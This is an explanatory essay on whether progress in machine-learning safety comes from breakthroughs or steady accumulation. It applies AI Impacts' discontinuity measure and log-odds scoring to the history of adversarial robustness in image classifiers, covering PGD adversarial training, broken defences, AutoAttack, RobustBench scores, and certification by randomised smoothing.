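# Breakthroughs and steady accumulation in past progress on machine-learning safety problems

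## What counts as a breakthrough and how progress is measured

Machine-learning safety is the branch of AI research that tries to make learned systems dependable. Its longer-running problems include making image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering with their inputs, working out what happens inside a network, turning human preferences into a training target, and making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. Alignment is the broader aim of getting AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, to pursue what people want from them.

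People who plan alignment work disagree about what kind of progress to expect. Some look for a decisive new idea because they think current methods will never work on much more capable systems. Others think that if anything works, it will be an accumulation of small gains. Funders who expect a decisive idea should back long shots and accept years without results, while those who expect small gains should choose measurable targets and pay for steady improvement on them. The two views may be compatible. If new ideas mostly come out of incremental work, a funder who cuts that work will also lose most of the new ideas.

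### Networks, training and benchmarks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. An image classifier is a network that takes in a picture's pixels and returns a label. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The network computes long lists of intermediate numbers between input and output, and the list at any one point is called an activation.

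Training sets a network's weights. A formula reduces the network's mistakes on some examples to a single number, the loss. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each weight would raise the loss. The program shifts each weight slightly the opposite way and repeats with fresh examples, often millions of times. Nobody writes the network's behaviour as rules, so researchers learn how it behaves largely by testing it. A benchmark is a fixed test with a score, which lets them compare methods published years apart.

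### Four things people call a breakthrough

A breakthrough is a new idea, method or formulation after which researchers approach a problem differently or some measure of the problem improves much faster than before. Accumulation is progress through many modest improvements to methods, data, scale and measurement, none of which dominates.

In looser everyday use, "breakthrough" covers four kinds of event, which affect benchmark scores very differently. The first is stating a problem by showing that trusted systems fail in a way nobody had tested. This can redirect a whole field, but it doesn't immediately improve any system, and scores on the new benchmark start out very poor. The second is inventing a method, which is what most people picture and should raise scores. The third is correcting a measurement, which adds to researchers' knowledge but tends to lower scores because a tougher test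 shows that some apparent gains weren't real. The fourth is applying more scale or data to an existing method, which can raise scores sharply without any new idea.

Confusing these kinds of progress undermines arguments about strategy. A leap that came from scale is not evidence for a plan that depends on someone inventing a method. A field can also spend a decade making real breakthroughs in stating problems and correcting tests while its systems barely improve.

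### Years of progress at the old rate

How big does a jump have to be before it deserves the name? AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, has a usable answer. AI Impacts studies how AI is likely to develop, and it wanted to know how often technologies in general leap ahead, as a baseline for expecting leaps in AI. Its unit is time. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which an advance beat the date on which the old trend would have delivered it:

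years ahead = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a researcher decides whether the trend so far looks linear or exponential and where it starts, then calculates the average rate between its first and last points. The method excludes advances with fewer than two earlier points because they have no earlier trend to compare against. Because the calculation subtracts the elapsed years, a century's worth of progress after a century of stagnation counts as zero.

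In an invented example, the best accuracy on a benchmark rises two points a year, from 84% in 2014 to 90% in 2017, and then a new method reaches 99% in 2018. At the old rate, that nine-point gain would have taken four and a half years. It took one, so the method arrived three and a half years early. Any laboratory would celebrate this result, but AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity, because it records only those of at least ten years. It calls a discontinuity large if it reaches a hundred years, and "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly breaks with a well-formed trend.

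The group gathered around ninety suggestions of abrupt progress and found enough data to examine a few dozen trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the number as 37 at the start and 38 in the summary; the project's main page has 38. Ten events were both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in structure height
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, in ship size
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, in message speed
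- the Paris Gun of 1918, in altitude
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in crossing speed
- the George Washington Bridge, in span length
- the first nuclear weapons, in explosive power by weight
- the first intercontinental missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon
- the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, in working temperature

Nuclear weapons are the starkest example of a breakthrough. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, an advance that would have taken some seven thousand years at the earlier rate of progress.

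Another 53 events made smaller or less clear jumps. Large robust jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress on average, and 12 of the 38 trends had at least one. These figures are biased towards the breakthrough view because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, and it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. Even so, roughly two thirds of the trends showed no large, clear jump, though for some of them the data covered too short a period to rule one out.

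Several of the ten also involved less novelty than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea. It never filled its holds, and nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until one had the range to cross in 1919. Sixteen years of accumulated progress then entered the record at once and looked like a leap of 351 years at the earlier rate.

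Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and that in 14 of those a change of pace coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the rate of progress after a breakthrough can matter more than the jump itself, and measuring only the jump will underestimate some of the most important ideas.

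### Why the verdict moves

Whether an advance counts as a breakthrough depends heavily on the measure. By AI Impacts' figures, the 1858 telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend for sending a 140-character message. But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons, likewise, were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. Some of the study's measures track what AI Impacts calls product features, which are good qualities that fall well short of a product's whole purpose. These measures averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all others. Most safety benchmarks seem to measure features in this sense. Resisting one specified attack is a good quality in a model but falls well short of making it safe, so jumps on benchmarks are likely to be more common than jumps in safety.

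The choice of earlier trend matters just as much. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially, but 11 to 13 years early if it had been following the hyperbolic curve that fits the naval data better. Neither of the study's two AI trends contained a jump of ten years. Chess program ratings climbed very smoothly from 1984 to 2018. In the ImageNet image-labelling contest, AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a trend that was two years old. AlexNet changed how nearly everyone in the field worked, so it counts as a breakthrough under the definition above even though it produced no discontinuity. This difficulty is worse for new safety problems, because there is no earlier trend to compare the first method with.

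When a trend is steep, a jump of a given size represents fewer years of progress. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Models of the older kind gained 6 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend. A rise of 14 points a year from the 137 that OpenAI's o1-mini scored in September 2024 would have reached about 167 by then, so the record was roughly half a year ahead. On a similar index for computer security, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of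 trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and rightly treats that as a major advance. A ten-year threshold would miss it, which is a reason to report the size of a jump in years or months and keep AI Impacts' cut-offs for the history of technologies such as bridges and ships.

### Scales that stop at 100%

Most benchmark scores are percentages, so they can't rise above 100. The invented benchmark above had ten points left to gain in 2017. At two points a year, it would have reached 100 in 2022, so even a perfect score in 2018 would have been only four years early, too small a jump to count as a discontinuity.

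Measuring progress in log-odds removes this particular distortion. The odds of a correct answer are the share right divided by the share wrong, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Going from 50% to 75% triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1. Going from 90% to just over 96% also triples them, from 9:1 to 27:1. The two improvements are therefore equal in log-odds, although the first is about four times as large in percentage points. This seems fairer, since halving the errors of a system that rarely errs is often as hard as halving those of a poor one, and in safety the last few errors may matter most.

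On this scale, the hypothetical method's jump from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by eleven, from 9:1 to 99:1. The odds had been rising by about 20% a year, and at that pace an elevenfold rise takes a little over thirteen years. The jump took one year, so the method was about twelve years early. The same five scores therefore put the method three and a half years early on one scale and twelve on the other, which fall on opposite sides of AI Impacts' threshold.

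There is some theory behind the choice. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a score follows an S-shaped logistic curve in the gap between a model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D, with a slope α for each benchmark. Rearranged, the equation reads:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α(C − D)

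Equal steps in log-odds on one benchmark correspond to equal steps in capability only if the assumed S-shaped curve relating capability to scores is correct. The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data equally well and would space the models differently. It adds that part of the apparent speed-up of 2024 may come from newer tests that separate models more sharply. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, raises a more basic worry about FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A 20-point gain there could reflect much better mathematics or one new skill that unlocked sixty similar problems. Changing the scale can't show which of these happened, so someone has to check which problems the model solved.

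These objections seem right. Log-odds correct for the ceiling on test scores, but they don't turn a score into a measure of ability, let alone of safety. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so analysts trim them, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) does at 0.5% and 99.5%. The real range of scores can also be narrower than 0% to 100%, because guessing earns 25% on a four-option test and faulty questions can lower the ceiling.

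Flat stretches of a chart call for similar caution. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses "stagnation" to mean that the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and "saturation" to mean that those scores are also close to the highest the test allows. A saturated test no longer gives information about the best models. When scores bunch together well below the maximum, the problem itself may be hard to make progress on, and a new idea would help most there.

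### What hindsight does to the record

Korzekwa (2022) reports in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that a recurring surprise in the AI Impacts study was how often rapid progress just before a famous invention drastically reduced or eliminated the calculated jump. The laser of 1960 followed the explosive argon flashes of the early 1940s, which were already far more intense than earlier lamps. Penicillin followed a drug so much better than its predecessors that people called it the "magic bullet". Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 had two obscure forerunners, from 1747 and 1788, that appear to have been far bigger jumps, though the records are too incomplete to trust.

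People also count later improvements as part of the original invention. Korzekwa observes that first versions are almost always terrible. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable failed within weeks, and eight years passed before another one worked. People now remember the later, reliable telegraph but date it to the first message. A famous name thus gets credit for work that other people did before and after. Korzekwa gives roughly even odds that at least one of the patterns in the essay is mostly wrong.

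An idea can be new even if it has forerunners. For any supposed breakthrough in safety research, five questions recover most of the detail that is lost in hindsight. What was the new idea, and was it a method, a newly stated problem, a better test or more scale? What preceded it, and how fast was that work already moving? How large was the jump, and on which measure, using log-odds if the scale stops at 100%? How long did the idea take to reach use? What produced the later gains? The last question is usually the hardest in machine learning, because larger and better models can raise a safety score even when nobody has improved the safety method.

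## Training image classifiers to resist small perturbations

A classifier can label nearly every test photograph correctly and still mislabel one when someone changes its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered this weakness and named the altered inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

Researchers had mostly assumed that a good classifier would be stable in the immediate neighbourhood of an image it recognised. To test this, the team looked for the smallest change r that would make a network give an image x some chosen wrong label l. An exact search was too hard, so they minimised

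c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network moves towards the wrong label. Adjusting c then gives roughly the smallest change that still works. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. In one demonstration they altered a set of quite different photographs, almost invisibly, until AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich".

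Random noise had a much weaker effect than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% with noise that made the digits hardly readable, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Many of the adversarial images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

This breakthrough stated a problem but made no classifier more robust. The team tried the obvious remedy of mixing adversarial examples into the training data, which cut a small digit classifier's error on ordinary images to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a standard technique. But Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that this remedy was impractical because each adversarial example required a slow search. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, needs only one step. It computes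 whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's loss, then moves every value by a fixed amount ε in that direction.

### Training against the worst permitted change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, brought attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, and E is the average over all images. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted change that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low despite that change. If the worst-case loss is close to zero for every image, no permitted change can fool the network.

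Most of the later results use CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The attacker is usually allowed to change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit researchers write as 8/255.

The inner problem has no exact solution that anyone can compute for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step attack in smaller steps:

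x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

1. Start from the original image plus a random permitted change.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L of the loss with respect to every colour value in the image.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has strayed too far back to the nearest permitted one. This is the projection, Π.
5. Repeat from the second step.

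For example, a colour value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, steps of 2 take it to 105 and 107, and then it stops at the limit of 108.

Adversarial training runs this attack on each batch of training images and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. On CIFAR-10, the attack took seven steps of size 2. By Danskin's theorem, such updates reduce the worst-case loss if the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss fell steadily in practice.

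PGD is an approximate attack, and because the loss has many local maxima across the possible changes to an image, it might have been stopping at low ones. The team restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the maxima it reached had almost the same loss. They conjectured that a network able to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained this way sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

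The resulting CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 87.3% of ordinary images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. This was a very large gain, since a classifier with standard training scores 0% under strong attack, but it can't be expressed in years of progress because there was no earlier trend to compare it with. The method had forerunners. Training on adversarial examples dated from 2013, the min-max formula has roots in the statistics of the 1930s and 1940s, and two groups had already applied versions of it to neural networks. The new parts were a stronger attack inside the training loop, a larger network, and evidence that the combination worked. The method still counts as a breakthrough as defined earlier, because nearly all later progress on this benchmark builds on it.

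### Defences that failed under proper testing

Over the next few years many defences appeared to match or beat adversarial training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the field's main conferences. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Four fell to 0% accuracy. The other two defences were the method of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy, and a close relative of it.

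A defence with obfuscated gradients hides the direction an attacker needs without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a defence might round every pixel value before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot use it to find an attack. Attackers got around this by running the image through the rounding as usual but computing the gradient as if the rounding did nothing, a method they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They averaged the gradient over many random draws to attack defences that add randomness. Other defences run so many computations in sequence that gradients vanish or explode, and for these the attackers rewrote the problem in different variables.

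The paper also listed warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, or an attacker with no access to the network beating one with full access. Researchers proposing new defences began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that some defences obfuscate gradients without showing the listed signs, so passing the checklist does not prove that a defence is robust.

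Two years after the ICLR study, testing looked much better. The share of defence papers that tried an adaptive attack, one designed for the specific defence, had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from the top conferences and broke every one. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they fixed the list before they knew the outcomes and needed no new technical tools. The defence papers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

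*Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) found that defences were failing in the same way as before, although Carlini had expected the answer to be "undeniably". The essay gives three causes: proper testing is hard; each big conference received between fifty and a hundred defences, too many for the few qualified reviewers; and an author who breaks their own defence after six months of work has nothing to publish. Reviewers also tended to reject papers with modest claims, so authors had a reason to claim robustness against everything. Carlini wrote, "I'd rather see people instead try to do something incremental, well". If this diagnosis is right, the demand for breakthroughs helped cause many false claims of breakthroughs to be published.

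Defences continued to fail after the warnings. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a method that combines a network's internal readings of an image at several noisy resolutions. Standard adaptive attacks cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. Carlini showed in a talk that attacking a defence from a leading security conference made the classifier *more* accurate. He reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of code, and accuracy dropped to about 5%.

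### How the record became trustworthy

Defences are hard to test because robust accuracy depends on the worst change anyone could make to an image. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but an attack can fail either because the network is robust or because the attack was poor. Every published robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a careless attack makes it misleadingly high.

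Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of the inflated robustness results to weaknesses in the standard projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, including its fixed step size. Their version starts with large steps. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.

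The other weakness was the usual loss. When a network is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Simply multiplying all the network's output scores by a large number can cause this, without altering a single decision. Croce and Hein proposed a loss that such rescaling can't affect:

−(score of the correct class − best score of any other class) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

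Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

Croce and Hein's test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD, one with each loss, the third looks for the smallest successful change, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so researchers can't accidentally weaken it when testing their own defences. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. This breakthrough in measurement at first made the field's results look worse.

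This is in tension with the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) accommodates both views. Models entered must have usable gradients, give the same answer each time, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. The organisers run AutoAttack on these models and publish any lower score that an adaptive attack achieves. A warning appears if the random search does noticeably better than the gradient attacks.

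A defence called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the network's internal state changes abruptly when the input changes slightly. The original evaluation found 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5% and issued the warning, and repeating the random search thirty times lowered it to 7.4%.

The most recent correction changes which classifier ranks first. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, takes a finished classifier and suppresses small variations in its internal features. It scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and Bunzel (2026) still calls it the most robust in *VanillaBench*, which ranks models by AutoAttack alone. An attack using BPDA, the 2018 technique, reduces that score to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the classifier MeanSparse modifies, so the real record is 73.71%. The same attack also put MeanSparse below the original model in the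 leaderboard's two other comparisons, one on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with a hundred classes. AutoAttack's warning had not appeared in any of the three comparisons.

### What raised the score from 44% to 74%

The table excludes entries trained on real photographs from outside CIFAR-10, which have a clear advantage and should be tracked separately. It shows the best of the other entries, judged by the lowest robust accuracy measured under any attack. RobustBench does not count synthetic images, which are made by image generators, as extra data. In the network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width.

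| Year | Main change | Network | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training with PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% | 84.92% |
| 2020 | Larger network, refined training | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 85.29% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% | 88.74% |
| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 93.25% |
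| 2023 | Redesigned architecture | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, larger network | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The first row is the method of Mądry and colleagues, who measured 45.8% in their own test. Years of stronger attacks have lowered that figure by less than two points, which is good evidence that the robustness was real.

TRADES introduced a loss that rewards correct answers on ordinary images and separately penalises the network when an attack changes its answer, with a setting that balances the two. It added nine points on a network of the same size. Increasing size alone helped much less. Two 2020 entries from a single paper, one using WideResNet-34-20 and the other the much deeper WideResNet-70-16, differed by only 0.3 points.

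Synthetic data contributed most. Between 2020 and 2023 the score rose by 13.6 points on the same network design, nearly half the gain since 2018. Other details of training also changed, so synthetic images don't account for the entire rise. But the 2023 entry scored higher than the 2021 entry with half as many synthetic images, because much better image generators had become available. Researchers had built those generators to make better pictures, so a large part of this safety improvement came from general progress in AI that adversarial training could use.

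Scores for entries that used real extra data rose earlier and then levelled off. They reached 59.53% in 2019 with unlabelled photographs, 65.87% in October 2020 and 66.56% in March 2021. The only higher scores in that category come from entries that modify or combine classifiers already trained on synthetic images.

From 2018 to 2023, the record without extra data rose by 27.0 points, or 5.4 a year. The 2024 entry added 2.64 points, about half a year of progress at that rate. Since it came a year after the previous record, it was half a year behind the trend by AI Impacts' formula. The result is similar in log-odds. The odds of a correct answer under attack had been growing by about 26% a year, and the 2024 entry raised them by 14%, or 0.58 years of progress. However, the two conferences were only about eight months apart, so the entry is roughly on trend when counting in months instead of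 whole years.

The arrival of synthetic data in 2021 is a better candidate for a jump. It came between four months and a year and a half early, depending on whether the entries are dated by year or month, and by conference or first release. Even a year and a half is far below the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. After the founding breakthrough, progress looks like accumulation with a few uneven steps.

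### Did progress stop in 2020?

Carlini has argued that progress nearly stopped after 2020. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers meant as a cautionary tale, Carlini showed a chart of the best CIFAR-10 scores under AutoAttack. Progress up to 2020 was roughly linear on a log-odds scale, and extending the line suggested a score of about 90% some four years later. Instead, the scores flattened out, even though the field had by then produced around nine thousand papers.

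The leaderboard supports much of this. The best score of any kind rose almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020, from 44.04% to 65.87%, but less than 8 points in the following four years. In log-odds, yearly progress after 2020 was about a fifth as fast as before. At the earlier log-odds pace, the best score would have reached 92% in 2024, close to Carlini's projection.

But the 2020 figure depends on extra real photographs, while the 2024 figure does not. Among entries without extra data, the score rose from 57.14% to 73.71% over the same four years, or 4.1 points a year, compared with 6.6 before. In log-odds, the pace fell by only about 30%. Most of the apparent plateau comes from one source of data running out while another took two or three years to overtake it. Carlini could fairly reply that the gains from the second source were mostly a matter of scale, since the defence changed little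 and each further point required many millions of additional images.

The case for a plateau is stronger after 2024. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard still dated from 2024. Papers continue to appear. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports that an add-on module improves a small adversarially trained network by about five points on a combined score over several attacks. Since MeanSparse was also an add-on that altered internal features, this gain should be tested with an adaptive attack designed for the module before anyone relies on it. Two years without a new record is weak evidence that the problem has no better solution, because researchers may have moved on to language models.

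### A ceiling near 90%

Could more scale finish the job? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the work behind the 73.71% record, set out to answer this. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images from seven generators of different quality. To the results they fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the resources used. The main one is

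L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. In the full version B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images, so the team could estimate what perfect images would achieve.

The formula indicated that the previous best networks were too large and had been trained on too few images. A network less than a third the size of the 2023 WideResNet-70-16 beat it by about a point with the same amount of computation, and more computation then produced the record.

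The long-range prediction was much less encouraging. Even with unlimited perfect images, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, several hundred million times as many as the record model required. 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time would need roughly 3,000 years to perform them. Accuracy would level off near 90% in any case.

To find out why, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record classifier. The people did about 25% worse on these than on the untouched versions. Assuming they would have labelled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because fewer than two of the four labellers had found the right class and no person had done so with high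 confidence. Some of the invalid images no longer showed anything clear. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier because the attack had in effect drawn a different object. Without the invalid images, the classifier's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The exact figures are unreliable because only three people, all from the research team, labelled the images, and 10^30 operations is far outside the range of the experiments. The invalid images are stronger evidence, because anyone can inspect them. They put the highest achievable score on the benchmark well below 100%, and they mean that the pace before 2020 could not have continued for much longer. A lower maximum also makes late gains count for more, but progress in 2024 was still slower than the earlier pace. If the log-odds calculation uses 90% as its maximum instead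 of 100%, that year's gain is equivalent to 0.68 years of earlier progress.

The estimate of 10^30 operations assumes present methods. It suggests that merely scaling up these methods will become unaffordable long before it reaches the ceiling, which is the best argument in this record for funding the search for a new idea.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust classifiers are less accurate than ordinary ones on unperturbed images. Papers usually compare a new robust model only with earlier robust models, which hides this loss. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers and found that the robust models were less accurate on every benchmark. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the robust models averaged 87.49% on unperturbed images, twelve points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.50%. Part of that gap exists because the robust models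 use older network designs. When each was compared with an ordinary network of the same or the closest available design, the average loss was 7.6 points.

As classifiers have become more robust, they have also made fewer errors on ordinary images. The 2018 classifier mislabelled almost 13% of them, and the 2024 record holder mislabels 6.3%. But the best ordinary classifier mislabels only 0.5%, so the most robust one still makes about twelve times as many errors. The gap in accuracy is wider on harder benchmarks, where the ten most robust models trail the best ordinary classifier by an average of 13 percentage points on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100.

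Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change that the trainer specified. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this as one of the method's limits, along with lower accuracy on unaltered images and the difficulty of applying it to larger models. Defences with mathematical guarantees, such as randomised smoothing, avoid the uncertainty about untried attacks, but the changes they cover are typically too small for a person to see.

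## Provable robustness

Attacks give only an upper limit on a classifier's robustness, but a certificate gives a lower limit. A certificate is a proof that no change smaller than a stated size will alter the classifier's answer for a particular image, whatever attack is used. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and can also certify up to that size, so its accuracy under attacks within that size can't be lower. Certified accuracy counts only correctly labeled images because a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust.

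Most certificates for images measure a change by its straight-line distance, or ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value, with values running from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5 lets an attacker move one value by half its range, or a thousand values by about 4 steps out of 255. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it moves each value by a third of a step, which nobody could see. The CIFAR-10 attacks described above can move every value by 8 steps, so the scores against them are not comparable with the ones below.

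### Bounding every layer

Early certificates bounded how much a change to the input could grow as it passed through the network. If one layer can stretch the difference between two inputs at most threefold and the next at most twofold, the two layers together can stretch it at most sixfold. Multiplying the limits for all the layers gives a limit K for the whole network, which is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. If a network chooses between two classes by the sign of its output f(x), the output has to move by at least |f(x)| before the answer changes, so changing the input by less than |f(x)|/K can't change the answer.

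K grows very quickly with depth. Twenty layers that can each double a difference give a K of over a million. The real network stretches differences far less, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most. The bound is therefore true, but the certified distance is too small to be useful. Other methods tracked the set of activations that a changed image could produce, adding a safety margin at each layer, and these margins compounded in the same way.

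Exact solvers avoid this slack, but as of early 2019 they had only handled networks of up to about 100,000 activations. Researchers could also train a network so that its bounds stayed tight, though this severely impaired the network. For example, one leading method drove many of the weights to zero.

### Taking a vote under noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, didn't look inside the network at all. They built a new classifier around it, whose answer for an image is whichever label the network gives most often to noisy copies of that image. The noise is Gaussian: every colour value shifts by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. To certify an image:

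1. Make 100 noisy copies, run the network on each and note the most frequent label.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit p on the true probability of the label, using a method that errs at most one time in a thousand.
4. If p is a half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the label and the guaranteed radius.

The radius is

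radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. A bare majority earns nothing, because Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 0.99, so the radius is about 0.5.

Changing an image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount, and there is a limit to how many votes that shift can change. For a given winning share p, the network that loses the most votes is one that divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Cohen and Kolter's team proved this with an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 statistical result. For that network, a move of distance d cuts the winning share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. In the example, a move of 0.25 cuts it from 84% to 69%, and a move of 0.5 cuts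 it to 50%, where the label stops winning. Any other network with the same p keeps at least as large a share. The result is tight, meaning that nobody who knows only p can prove a larger radius.

The proof assumes nothing about the network's design, so it works for networks of any size. But noise lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of ordinary images correctly with σ = 0.25 and only 44% with σ = 1. Certifying large radii requires heavy noise, because even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a distance of slightly less than 4σ. The network must also train on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) collects older CIFAR-10 results that show certified accuracy of only 10% to 13% without such training, hardly better than guessing among ten classes.

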